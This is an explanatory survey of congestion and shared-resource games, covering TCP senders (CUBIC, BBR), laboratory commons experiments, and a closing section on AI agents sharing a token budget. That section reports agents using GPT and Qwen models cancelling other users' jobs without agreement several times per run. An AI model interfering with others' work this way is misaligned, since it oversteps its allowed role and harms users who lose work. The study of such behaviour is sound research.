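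This agreement supports the mechanism, but the evil hosts cheated inefficiently, because much of the link capacity they took went to unneeded copies of packets. A host that kept its high limit and resent only lost packets would gain more and waste less of the link.

In 2002, Akella, Seshan and colleagues, in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, let each sender vary how fast it raised its limit on data in transit and how far it cut that limit after a loss. They used analysis and simulation to find the Nash equilibria, which depended on the version of TCP. With Reno, an early version, the equilibria were reasonably efficient when routers dropped packets only once their queues were full. With SACK, a later version in which receivers report exactly which packets have arrived, the equilibria were very inefficient, even when routers used RED, a method that starts dropping packets before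 the queue is full.

*Exploring Congestion Control* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) attributes this to how the two versions recover from lost packets. A Reno sender that loses more than a few packets in quick succession has to stop, wait and start again, so sending too fast hurts the sender itself. A SACK sender can lose many packets and carry on, so the improvement in recovery also removed much of the penalty for causing losses.

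A SACK sender that shows restraint can leave much of its available capacity unused. In one simulation, where this capacity kept jumping up and down, the standard rule of cutting the sending limit in proportion used 52% of it, while a greedier rule that subtracted a fixed amount used 96%. The standard rule did best under a different pattern of changes.

*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* found that a simple mechanism based on CHOKe was enough to produce efficient equilibria with SACK, without a separate queue for each sender. Under CHOKe, a router compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same connection. A connection that fills much of the queue loses packets most often, and the router does not need to track what each connection has sent.

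### Users who wait for a quiet moment

People also decide whether to use the network at all. Huberman and Lukose (1997), in *Social Dilemmas and Internet Congestion*, argued that users who are not charged for how much they send will use bandwidth greedily, because each thinks their own use makes little difference. In their model, people who run into delays try again later, while people who find the network fast use it heavily. They decide independently, without knowing the true state of the network. The model predicts short, irregular spikes of congestion.

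To test this, Huberman and Lukose measured round-trip times between Stanford University and a computer in Britain. They sent nearly 10,000 test messages in about 45 minutes, according to *Internet congestion stirs up data storms* (Peterson, 1997). Long delays appeared at random times and lasted a fraction of a second. Tests within the United States, and even within the San Francisco Bay Area, gave similar results.

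The spikes fit the model but do not show that people's choices caused them. The test messages recorded only delay, not who was using the network or why, and few people decide to stop browsing and start again within a fraction of a second. Packets that arrive in bunches by chance, or TCP senders that fill a queue and then back off, could also produce short spikes. Huberman and Lukose offered their account only as a possible mechanism.

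Brief congestion gives users a reason to cancel a slow download and start it again. If half of all attempts take 1 second and half take 9, the average wait is 5 seconds. A user who restarts every attempt that takes longer than 1 second waits 2 seconds on average. Maurer and Huberman (1999), in *Restart Strategies and Internet Congestion*, asked whether restarting still works when everyone does it.

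Maurer and Huberman simulated 500 users who went online whenever they expected a delay below a fixed threshold. When all of them restarted slow downloads, the network at first seemed faster, so more users went online. Delays grew until the expected wait, with restarts, was back near the threshold. Users who restarted were then about as well off as when nobody did, and anyone who did not restart waited longer. Maurer and Huberman concluded there was no dilemma, because restarting was always the better choice and universal restarting did no harm.

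That result assumes that restarting adds no load, which is true only if servers cancel abandoned requests. Maurer and Huberman acknowledged that servers of the time did not. Each repeated request joined the queue, and the server worked on it until it detected that the client had disconnected. Without cancellation, restarts would waste capacity just as the evil hosts' duplicates do, and the dilemma could return.

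### CUBIC and BBR

The two main competing methods of congestion control today are CUBIC and BBR. CUBIC reduces its limit by 30% after a loss and then raises it again along a curve. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, sets its rate using estimates of the slowest link's speed and the round-trip time without queues. Its first version mostly ignores lost packets.

In Google's tests, one BBR connection took 40% of a link that it shared with one CUBIC connection, less than an equal share of 50%. Philip and colleagues report that later researchers used the same setting with 16 CUBIC connections and found that BBR still took 40%, while each CUBIC connection got less than 4%. An equal share would have been about 6%.

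Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) argued in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* that websites need not all adopt BBR, even if it takes more than its share of bandwidth. A few BBR senders among many CUBIC senders each get more than an equal share. But as more senders switch to BBR, their combined bandwidth grows more slowly than their number, so each one's advantage shrinks. In some networks, both methods give the same average rate at a certain mix. That mix is a Nash equilibrium, because one more switch to BBR would push BBR's average below CUBIC's, and one switch back would push CUBIC's below BBR's. If BBR keeps its advantage in every mix, the equilibrium is for everyone to use BBR.

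Mishra and colleagues tested this with 50 senders on links of 50 and 100 megabits per second. They ran every mix of CUBIC and BBR, from no BBR senders to 50, ten times for two minutes each. They then looked for equilibria, the mixes in which no sender would have got a higher rate by switching methods. Most equilibria contained both methods and fell within the range that their model had predicted, except when the router's queue was very long. Longer queues favoured CUBIC. Repeated trials often gave slightly different mixes, because a sender gains very little by switching near the equilibrium.

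They also tested 30 senders with round trips of 10, 30 or 50 milliseconds. At every equilibrium they found, the CUBIC users were those with the shortest round trips. CUBIC tends to favour senders with shorter round trips, and BBR favours those with longer ones.

A mixed equilibrium of this kind resembles chicken more than a prisoner's dilemma, since the better method depends on how many others use it. The model assumes that the link is always full, so no bandwidth is wasted, and at the equilibrium each sender gets about the same rate as if everyone used CUBIC. In a test with ten senders, packets queued for about as long whatever the mix, unless all ten senders used BBR, which keeps queues shorter. If everyone used BBR, they could all have the same rate with less delay, but where the equilibrium is mixed, a sender could raise its own rate by switching back to CUBIC.

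The study's predictions cover only long transfers that have settled into a steady pattern, as Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, noted in a mailing-list thread that Taht (2022) started about the paper. Mishra (2021), in *The game theory behind running CUBIC and BBR on the Internet*, had already warned that the Internet does not strictly follow economic game theory and that websites may care about more than speed.

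Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) showed in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* that the two methods' sending rates often rise and fall indefinitely instead of settling into a steady pattern. About every ten seconds, BBR almost stops sending for 200 milliseconds so that the queue can drain and it can measure the true round-trip time. CUBIC keeps sending, and if it has many packets in the queue at that moment, BBR's estimate is too high, by 34% in one experiment. BBR then keeps too many packets in transit for the next ten seconds, which causes losses and makes CUBIC slow down. At the next measurement the queue is nearly empty, so BBR gets an accurate estimate and sends less, and CUBIC speeds up again.

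Scherrer and colleagues ran every mix of ten senders on a link of 100 megabits per second with a fairly short queue. Models that assume steady rates, including that of Mishra and colleagues, predicted BBR's share less accurately than a model that followed the rates over time. BBR took more than its fair share throughout, and the imbalance was greatest when the rates fluctuated. By Mishra and colleagues' reasoning, every sender on that link would use BBR at equilibrium. A mixed equilibrium can still exist elsewhere, since websites choose by average performance, but a steady-state model may predict the wrong mix of senders. The second and third versions of BBR reduce the fluctuations but lose some fairness or responsiveness.

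Measurements of real websites do not yet show which outcome is coming. *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (Mishra et al., 2020) reported tests made between July and October 2019 from servers in five locations around the world. BBR ran on 18% of the 20,000 most popular websites but carried an estimated 40% of traffic, because those sites included some of the largest. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) also gives a figure of about 40%, which is consistent with a stable mix. However, that figure is an estimate taken from earlier work, so it is weak evidence that the mix has stopped changing.

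Gentler methods can lose bandwidth to more aggressive ones. Vegas, proposed in 1994, kept delays low and shared links evenly when every sender used it. Philip and colleagues report that it got so little bandwidth among Reno senders that people abandoned it. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would have shorter delays if all used Vegas, yet a sender gets more bandwidth by using Reno. *TCP ROCCET* (2025) found the same weakness in a new version of CUBIC for mobile networks that also responds to rising delay. This version shared bandwidth almost equally with copies of itself but lost out to ordinary CUBIC and to the third version of BBR when the router had a long queue.

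### Why the Internet has not collapsed

In Princeton CITP's *Congestion Control and the Tragedy of the Commons*, the computer scientist Edward Felten asked why senders slow down when each has a selfish reason not to. Almost all of them did slow down, even though self-interest should have brought the Internet to a halt.

Felten considered three explanations and doubted them all. Most people don't know how to cheat, but a company could sell them software that cheats for them. Microsoft supplied most of the software and wanted a working Internet, but other companies could still sell "booster" products. Felten also thought it unlikely that people were more altruistic online than elsewhere.

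Some companies have since exceeded the usual limits. *Congestion Control in the Wild* (Kunze, Rüth and Hohlfeld, 2019) reports that content delivery networks, which serve popular files from many locations, tune TCP beyond the recommended values to improve performance. *Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the file-sharing service Mega takes most of the capacity of the links it uses, partly because it opens several connections to transfer one file. In the same paper's tests, one file service left competing applications with as little as 16% of their fair share. The Internet has therefore kept working despite some greed, but it is unclear why greed has not spread further or done more damage.

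#### Restraint that depends on others

The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou asked, "Of which game is TCP/IP congestion control the Nash equilibrium?" Avramopoulos (2012), in *Architectural innovation*, proposed a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Many connections share one link, and in each round, every connection uses either TCP or a method with no congestion control. As in Ruth and Omar's daily game, restraint can be an equilibrium if each sender uses TCP only while the others do.

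The argument shows that restraint could last among selfish senders, but not that retaliation sustains it. The model assumes that players see what the others did in each round. A real sender detects lost packets and longer delays, but can seldom tell who caused them. Many connections also end within seconds, long before any punishment would matter. Avramopoulos offers no cases of senders giving up congestion control to punish a cheater.

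The account fits large companies better than individual connections. Researchers can identify a company's method and publish how it affects others. After a 2019 study showed that BBR did not yield bandwidth as the number of competing connections grew, the press criticised Google, which changed the method and funded further research. Companies also have a selfish reason for moderation, because they often run many connections at once and don't want them to starve one another. These pressures don't work on every company, as Mega's conduct shows.

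#### Senders that rarely meet

Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, suggest that the game seldom takes place. One sender's method affects another's share of capacity only if their packets pass through the same overloaded link and wait in the same queue, and both transfers last long enough to adjust. Brown and colleagues think this combination has become rare.

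Internet providers often limit each customer to the speed they pay for, or give each customer a separate queue, so a customer who ignores congestion control mainly slows down other people in the same home. Many providers also expand the links between networks before average use passes 60–70% of capacity. Most transfers are too short for congestion control to affect them, and most data is video, which needs only a certain rate. Even streamed video games use no more than 20–30 megabits per second, less than many home connections provide.

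Overload can occur without such a contest. Thousands of short transfers can fill a link between two providers, and no single sender could fix that by slowing down. When Netflix traffic overloaded its links to the American provider Comcast in 2014, the companies resolved the dispute by agreeing to add capacity.

Brown and colleagues looked for competition between senders in 9,894 speed tests that users ran in June 2023. They set aside 5,761 tests with too few data points. Of the rest, 4,008 were limited by the application or the receiver, and 90 appeared to use mobile networks, which keep users' traffic apart. That left 35 tests in which competition was still possible. Most of these showed few abrupt changes in speed, which they took as initial evidence that such competition is rare.

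This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the final number suggests. Brown and colleagues discarded more than half of the tests at the start and excluded any test that the application had held back, even briefly. They also acknowledge that such records can't show what a more aggressive sender would have obtained.

By contrast, Philip and colleagues (including Justine Sherry, who also co-wrote the paper by Brown and colleagues) write that most providers do little to police congestion between users and serve packets in order of arrival. If so, neighbours may still compete wherever their traffic shares a busy link. *Extending Low Latency Service Across the Internet* (2026) cites studies that found bottlenecks both inside providers' networks and between them. One found little lasting congestion on most links between networks, but prolonged congestion on a few that carried heavy traffic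 from particular companies.

Separate queues and spare capacity explain more of today's stability than retaliation does, because they limit what a cheat can take without anyone having to identify the cheat. They explain less of the early Internet's stability, when universities shared links with little protection from one another. Akella and colleagues found that Reno senders who sent too aggressively lost so many packets that they slowed themselves down, which helps explain stability in that period.

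### From simulated senders to real ones

A simulation can show what follows if senders behave in a given way. López and colleagues could turn one host evil and hold everything else constant, which nobody can do on the Internet. But researchers choose the behaviour in advance. Mishra and colleagues measured every mix of CUBIC and BBR and worked out where a sender choosing only for speed would stop switching to BBR. No website in their experiment made that choice itself. An engineer at a real company might never run that comparison, or might keep CUBIC because it works well enough.

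Philip, Ware and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting TCP Congestion Control Throughput Models & Fairness Properties At Scale* that BBR senders share bandwidth fairly with one another in conditions like those near users' homes, but can share it very unfairly at the scale of the Internet's core. Results for 10 or 50 senders may therefore not hold for the thousands that share a major link.

In tests on a private link, researchers also set up the competition themselves, so the results show how two methods divide a link when they compete, but not how often they do. Brown and colleagues propose measuring this with a sender that repeatedly speeds up and slows down while measuring whether other traffic responds. On an emulated link, the response was clearly stronger from long Reno and BBR transfers than from video, short transfers or traffic sent at a constant rate. Running the same probe on many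 real Internet paths would show how often senders compete for bandwidth.

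## Laboratory experiments with people

People in laboratory experiments decide for themselves how much of a resource to take, whereas simulated senders follow rules that researchers choose. Participants earn points according to a formula and exchange them for cash at the end, which economists call induced payoffs. Because the researchers wrote the formula, they can calculate the Nash equilibrium exactly and compare it with what people do. To do the same for a real server, they would need to know how much each job is worth to its user.

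### Four users under FIFO and Fair Share

In *Congestion allocation for distributed networks*, Chen, Razzolini and Turocy (2007) compared FIFO with Shenker's Fair Share rule. They recruited 240 students at the University of Michigan for 20 sessions of 50 rounds. A computer put the twelve participants in each session into new groups of four every round, so nobody could punish a particular person later for taking too much.

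In each round, people chose a demand of 0 to 20 units, which represented a rate of sending data. A unit was worth 48 points to one member of the group and 54, 58 and 60 to the others. The group also bore a congestion cost equal to the square of its total demand. Under FIFO, members bore this cost in proportion to their demands. Someone who took q units, each worth v, when the group took Q in total, therefore received

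q(v − Q).

This is the commons game with a different v for each user. Fair Share divided the same cost by Shenker's formula.

| Value of a unit | Demand at FIFO equilibrium | Payoff | Demand at Fair Share equilibrium | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 144 |
| 54 | 10 | 100 | 7 | 183 |
| 58 | 14 | 196 | 8 | 213 |
| 60 | 16 | 256 | 9 | 230 |
| Total | 44 | 568 | 30 | 770 |

All four users would be better off than at the FIFO equilibrium if they took 3, 8, 11 and 13 units, which would give a total payoff of 769. Like the original commons game, though, this one is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma. Moving from FIFO to Fair Share raises the total payoff by more than a third, but the heaviest user loses 26 points and would have reason to oppose the change.

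These payoffs exclude fixed sums that the researchers added for some participants in each round. The additions totaled 282 points per group under FIFO and 80 under Fair Share, which brought equilibrium earnings to 850 under both rules. Total earnings at equilibrium therefore don't show the loss from overuse.

In half the sessions, participants had full information. They knew how the game worked and saw everyone's demands and payoffs after each round. In the other half, they saw only their own demand and payoff, as network users usually do. The table gives averages over five sessions for each combination.

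| | FIFO, full information | Fair Share, full information | FIFO, limited information | Fair Share, limited information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched an equilibrium | 23% | 50% | 16% | 19% |
| Average distance from equilibrium, in units | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Share of the highest possible total payoff | 62% | 85% | 55% | 75% |

With full information, equilibrium choices made up 20–27% of choices in the FIFO sessions and 41–63% in the Fair Share sessions. This comparison favours FIFO, because the researchers counted any of three neighbouring demands as a match under FIFO but only one under Fair Share. FIFO had 19 equilibria, all with a total demand of 44, because people had to choose whole units. Random choices would have matched 14% of the time under FIFO and 5% under Fair Share. FIFO users with limited information therefore did little better than chance on this measure,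 although their choices were closer to equilibrium than random ones, which would have been 5.3 units away on average.

Total payoff was consistently higher under Fair Share than under FIFO. Even the worst Fair Share session with limited information reached 73% of the maximum, compared with 66% for the best FIFO session with full information.

Most of FIFO's loss came from the equilibrium rather than from people's mistakes. Equilibrium play would earn 64% of the highest possible total, 881, under FIFO and 87% under Fair Share. With full information, people came within about two percentage points of both figures. Chen and colleagues give much higher benchmarks, 96% for Fair Share and 94–98% for FIFO, but these include the fixed sums in equilibrium earnings and not in the maximum. The measured percentages evidently leave those sums out. Otherwise, FIFO users with full information would have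 earned less than half of the equilibrium payoff from using the network, which is far too low for choices so close to equilibrium.

### How people found the equilibrium

Chen and colleagues concluded that people approached equilibrium faster under Fair Share, whatever information they had, but they assumed that people started equally far from equilibrium under both rules. They also estimated starting points and speeds separately for each type of user. On average, those estimates put Fair Share users with full information closer to equilibrium at the start, at 2.9 units away compared with 4.7 under FIFO, and the distance then shrank at about the same rate under both rules.

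With limited information, Fair Share did speed up learning. Its users started further from equilibrium than FIFO users, at 7.3 units compared with 5.7, but approached it more than twice as fast. By the last round, they were an estimated 1.7 units away, compared with 3.4 for FIFO users.

People learn more from trial and error under Fair Share than under FIFO. The lightest user's payoff doesn't depend on how far the others exceed that user's demand, so changes in the payoff mostly reflect the user's own choices. Once the lightest user settles, the next lightest faces steady conditions and can settle too. In the sessions with limited information, the lightest user approached equilibrium fastest, followed by the next lightest. Under FIFO, every change by one person alters everyone's payoffs, so people who see only their own results can't tell which change was responsible.

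Mistakes can also lose a user more points under Fair Share than under FIFO. If the others are at equilibrium and the lightest user takes three units too many, that user loses 31 points under Fair Share but 9 under FIFO. At the average rate of pay, 9 points were worth one or two cents. Some FIFO users may have stopped searching for a better choice because it would have earned them so little more.

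Fair Share's advantage may not extend to every kind of work. Chen and colleagues fitted a learning model to their results and used it to simulate other payoffs. Fair Share still did better when each extra unit was worth the same as the last or less, but the two rules performed similarly when each extra unit was worth more.

### Two users with a payoff table

Four years earlier, Chen (2003), in *An experimental study of serial and average cost pricing mechanisms*, tested the same two rules with pairs of people. The equilibrium demands were 4 and 6 under Fair Share and 4 and 8 under FIFO. In the sessions with full information, people had a table of both users' payoffs for every pair of demands and played eight rounds, each with a new partner. In the last round, 89% of people chose the equilibrium demand under Fair Share and 81% did under FIFO, a difference that was not statistically significant.

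Fair Share still gave a small but significant advantage in total payoff, at 84% of the maximum compared with 81%. Even equilibrium play would have produced only a small difference, at 88% compared with 84%.

A complete payoff table is easy to read for two users, but for four it would need four dimensions. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why Fair Share and FIFO produced different rates of equilibrium play in the later experiment even with full information. The rates also differed in Chen's two-user game when people saw only their own results. Over 150 rounds with changing partners, people chose the equilibrium demand 56% of the time under Fair Share and 16% under FIFO. Total payoffs averaged 80% of the maximum under Fair Share and 63% under FIFO.

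In some of Chen's sessions, the heavier user could change demand only once every five rounds. In theory, this slowness is an advantage under FIFO, for the same reason that Ruth can gain from a script she can't stop in the game of chicken. The slow user can take 12 units, and the other user then adapts by taking only 2. Compared with the ordinary equilibrium, this raises the slow user's payoff by 13% and reduces the other user's by three quarters. Under Fair Share, the slow user gains no such advantage. When partners changed each round, people made the predicted FIFO choices only about 5% of the time. The slow users had only 30 decisions, so they may have had too little practice to discover their advantage.

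### Choosing when to use a service

In *Internet Congestion: A Laboratory Experiment* (2004), Daniel Friedman and Bernardo Huberman had people and simple automated players choose when to download files over the same simulated network in real time. Players earned money for each completed download and paid for time spent waiting, which tended to rise with the number of unfinished downloads. The Nash equilibrium predicted well how the network's capacity and random variation in delay would affect the results. But congestion used up even more of the possible profit than it would have at equilibrium, so players earned less. Some people earned considerably more than the automated players, whose behaviour created trends in congestion that people could exploit.

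Breinbjerg, Sebald and Østerdal (2014), in *Strategic Behavior and Social Outcomes in a Bottleneck Queue*, studied arrival times with a simpler experiment. They put 144 students in Copenhagen into groups of three, and each student chose when to arrive at a service that handled one person per period. Each student began with 480 points and lost 50 for each period before being served, plus another 40 for each period in the queue. If the three arrived one after another, nobody would queue and their average payoff would be 430.

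Under FIFO, arriving at opening time is a dominant strategy, so at equilibrium all three arrive then, and their average payoff is 390. The same is true if the service picks people from the queue at random. Under last in, first out (LIFO), the newest arrival goes first, which gives people a reason to come later. At the equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, each person arrives at opening time with probability 2/3 and one period later with probability 1/3, for an average payoff of 400.

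| Rule | Arrived at opening time | Predicted | Median wait, in periods | Predicted average wait | Median payoff | Predicted average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 79% | 100% | 0.79 | 1 | 409 | 390 |
| Random order | 71% | 100% | 0.78 | 1 | 410 | 390 |
| LIFO | 40% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.70 | 404 | 400 |

The waits and payoffs are averages over all the groups that a person could have joined, which removes the effect of chance in how groups were formed. People mostly did better than at equilibrium because some of them arrived later than a self-interested person would. Suppose two people arrive at opening time under FIFO and the third arrives two periods later. The third gives up 10 points, getting 380 instead of an average of 390, and the other two gain 90 between them, each averaging 435 instead of 390.

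LIFO shortened waits, as predicted, but didn't raise payoffs above those of the other rules. Many people arrived so late that they lost more from being served later than they gained from waiting less. *An Experiment on Behavior in Queues* (Baccara, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a different queueing problem. Its participants were nearly rational under FIFO but too choosy under LIFO, which narrowed LIFO's advantage.

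Students also considered LIFO unfair. On a scale from −2 (strongly unfair) to 2 (strongly fair), those who rated the rules before using them gave FIFO an average of 1.4, random order −0.7 and LIFO −1.4. An operator who switched to LIFO would therefore risk complaints for a benefit that did not appear in the experiment.

Each student used each rule only once and had no chance to learn from earlier rounds. Breinbjerg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rapoport and colleagues with 20 players under FIFO. The group's overall arrivals matched the equilibrium, but individual behaviour did not.

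### Eight people and a common pool

A series of experiments at Indiana University studied common-pool resources in general rather than computers. Walker, Gardner and Ostrom's *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource* (1990) reports some of the experiments, and Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) summarises the main results.

Eight people each received either 10 or 25 tokens per round, for 20 to 30 rounds. A token was worth 5 cents in a safe investment. Tokens in the common pool earned a joint return, which the participants divided in proportion to what they had put in. If the group put in X tokens, the pool returned 23X − X²/4 cents. Compared with investing everything safely, someone who put x tokens into the pool gained

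x(72 − X)/4 cents.

This is the commons game again, with a capacity of 72 tokens. With eight users, each puts in 8 tokens at equilibrium, for a total of 64. The group gains the most when the total is 36, and the equilibrium gives it 40% of that gain.

When people had 10 tokens each, they achieved 37% of the greatest possible gain, close to the equilibrium figure. When they had 25, they achieved −3%, so they would have earned slightly more by leaving the pool alone. The equilibrium in both versions is for each person to put in 8 tokens, but few people put in exactly that number. People put in more until returns fell sharply, then cut back, and put in more again once returns recovered.

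Ostrom wrote that game theory did not explain these swings or the gap between the two versions. The limit on tokens may explain the gap. Eight people with 10 tokens each can exceed the pool's capacity by at most 8 tokens, but with 25 each they can exceed it by 128, so their mistakes can do much more damage. A 1997 study by Peter Deadman supports this account. Simple programs that followed rules of thumb like the participants' produced similar swings and the same gap.

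An older economic model fits the 25-token result better than the Nash equilibrium does. Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) tested its prediction, derived from Scott Gordon's work, that users consider only the average return from a resource and ignore how their own use lowers it. Users who think this way keep adding tokens until the pool returns no more than the safe investment, which happens at 72 tokens.

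The comparison suggests that even a loose cap can help an administrator. The ten-token cap is more than twice an equal share of the optimum, and it leaves the equilibrium unchanged because nobody takes that many tokens at equilibrium. It can still limit the damage done by people who take more than the equilibrium amount.

Heavy use can also destroy some resources. In *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave participants a shared resource that overuse might permanently destroy. When the equilibrium carried a significant risk of destruction, every group destroyed the resource, usually quickly. In another version, one equilibrium was completely safe and offered nearly the best possible returns, but participants did not settle there. These results suggest that people may not keep their use of a shared server at a safe level when heavier use might, but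 won't certainly, crash it.

### Talk, fines and agreements

The Indiana researchers then let people talk to or fine one another. Because each game had a limited number of rounds, standard theory predicts that neither option will help. Promises aren't binding, and people who care only about their own earnings won't pay to punish others. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1991) tested whether people could still make commitments and enforce them without outside help.

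| What participants could do | Tokens each | Share of the greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choose without communicating | 10 | 37% |
| Choose without communicating | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before each round | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| Talk before each round | 25 | 62% |
| Fine one another | 25 | 39% before the cost of fines |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fines |
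| Agree on their own limits and fines | 25 | 93% |

Participants left their computers and sat facing one another to talk. They worked out how much to invest, made promises and returned to their computers to choose in private. Afterwards they saw only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. In many groups, a general complaint such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was enough to change the cheats' behaviour. People broke their agreements 5% of the time with 10 tokens and 13% of the time with 25.

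Broken promises also did more damage when people had more tokens. If everyone agrees to share the optimum equally and one person then takes the amount that earns them the most, the group's gain falls by about 2% when that person has 10 tokens and by 19% when they have 25. A cap on each user therefore also protects an informal agreement.

A participant could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another 10 to 80 cents. Participants fined each other much more often than theory predicted, and mostly fined those who had invested heavily. Some who had been fined appeared to retaliate against light investors, whom they suspected of having fined them. When participants could not talk to each other, the fees and fines cancelled out the group's gains from lower use.

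In the final version, people who had already played the game with fines could decide together whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much to invest. Four of six groups reached an agreement. They achieved 93% of the greatest possible gain and broke their agreements only 4% of the time. The two groups without an agreement achieved 56%. This is weak evidence that making rules caused the difference, because groups more willing to cooperate may also have been more likely to agree. The evidence for the effect of talking is stronger, because the researchers decided who could talk.

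In a later experiment, participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens in real time. A news release about the experiment, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), listed bandwidth among the resources that groups of users can manage for themselves under certain conditions.

A team that shares a server resembles the groups in the Indiana experiments in several ways. Total load is often easier to see than each person's part in it, people can talk, and they expect to keep sharing the machine. But the participants in the experiments all had the same payoffs and tables showing what each level of use would earn, so an equal split was an obvious agreement. Colleagues with different deadlines have to decide whose work matters more, and they may not know how much load the server can take. Talking is even less likely to help strangers on a public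 network.

### From paid participants to real users

These experiments used groups of two to twenty people. The loss from overuse in the commons game grows with the size of the group, so the possible loss on a large system may be greater than in these experiments. The results may also overstate people's ability to restrain one another, because someone who cuts back in a group of eight can see the total fall.

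When stakes are low, an experiment's broad patterns are more reliable than the exact choices people make. In the Indiana experiments with 10 tokens, moving from the equilibrium to the optimum would have raised each person's earnings from 66 to 91 cents per round, a noticeable but small gain. A researcher whose job must finish before a deadline may have much more to lose by limiting their use, and may be less willing to keep a promise to do so.

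The experimenters set the payoffs, which also limits the conclusions. The experiments can show how people respond to a given conflict between private and shared benefit, but not whether the users of a particular server face that conflict. Users who barely notice small delays, or who have little more work to run, may not overload the server under any rule. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the participants being compared faced similarly artificial conditions.

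The choice of participants can matter more than the rule. In Chen's sessions with full information, students and staff at the California Institute of Technology chose the Fair Share equilibrium 91% of the time, compared with 51% for those from Pasadena City College. Results under the two rules differed by at most 16 percentage points within either group. The gap between the groups might have narrowed with practice, since these sessions lasted only eight rounds and the Pasadena participants were still improving.

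## Experiments with AI agents that share a resource

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as sending a message or starting or cancelling a job. When several people each give work to an agent, the agents may share a server or token budget. Researchers don't script the agents' choices in experiments, just as they don't script those of human participants in a laboratory. But most experiments with agents use several copies of one model, which tend to make similar choices.

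### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave agents an overnight token budget that was too small for all the work their users wanted. They built 25 scenarios with 4 to 16 users and tested three arrangements, usually running each scenario 20 times under each arrangement. In the first, a single agent, the coordinator, handled every user's requests. In the second, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The third was the same but without messages. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the value under the best possible plan.

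| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not talk | 7% | 2% |

The agents never saw the values used for scoring, so they had to infer how much each job mattered from what its user said about deadlines and consequences. In one scenario, four users shared a budget of 100 million tokens.

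| Work | Tokens needed | What the user told the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tests for a product launch | 72 million | Monday's launch review depends on them |
| 10 runs for a research paper | 54 million | All are wanted, but later ones add less |
| 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| A two-stage build | 90 million | Friday is fine |

All the launch tests and five of the paper's runs would fit within the budget, using 99 million tokens in total. But every job starts automatically and needs about 15 hours at its planned speed. If no agent changes anything, the jobs together use 320,000 tokens a minute, and the budget runs out after a little over five hours. By then each user's work is about a third done and no job has finished. Somebody has to stop jobs early in the night, which helps explain why the silent teams scored so little.

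Many agents took no action, especially in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents in talking teams that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, it fell from 82% to 25%, or from about 3.3 active agents per team to 4. Larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not explain the whole fall. Paliskara and colleagues found that the lower scores of larger teams were associated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens spent on unfinished jobs.

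The rules let any agent cancel anyone's jobs, and the cluster's log recorded who had done it. Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because cancelling almost any job early leaves more tokens for the rest, though the users who lost their work might well object. The researchers used Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, to judge whether the agents had agreed, and did not check its judgements against those of people.

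Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own, instructed to treat the night's work as a whole, decide early and put tokens where they would do the most good. In some runs only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Both kinds of lead raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, these teams beat the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen. The comparison favours the lead because the coordinator's instructions were only "Do your best for everyone", with no warning against dividing the budget equally.

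### A queue for software changes

In a second test, four users each wanted a software fix merged into a shared project before a deadline. Each fix had to pass automatic checks on one or two shared machines. In the hardest of three scenarios, the checks needed 130 minutes of machine time but only 105 were available, so the best plan was to drop one fix.

Teams did better here than with the token budget. They achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinator. They were again weak at setting priorities. When a team merged two fixes, it merged the more valuable one first in only 19–49% of cases, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator.

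In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Telling every agent the release manager's order of priority, with no lead, raised the score of Opus 5 teams to 97%. Sonnet 5 teams reached only 67% that way, but 95% when the instructions also told the owner of the last fix to stand down. These last results come from about five runs each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

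### Is this a prisoner's dilemma?

The token budget runs out, so in one sense the agents overuse it, but the jobs start automatically and the agents mostly fail to stop them. If jobs run at their planned speeds, the four-user scenario is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each user gains by taking more whatever the others do.

If the owner of the launch tests withdraws all of them, the other three users still need 216 million tokens, so the budget still runs out and nobody gains. This resembles the collapsed equilibria of the commons game, in which no user can rescue the server alone. If everyone has agreed to the plan for 99 million tokens but the owner of the routine checks leaves them running, the total rises to 171 million. The budget then runs out before any job finishes, so that user gains nothing by refusing to cut back.

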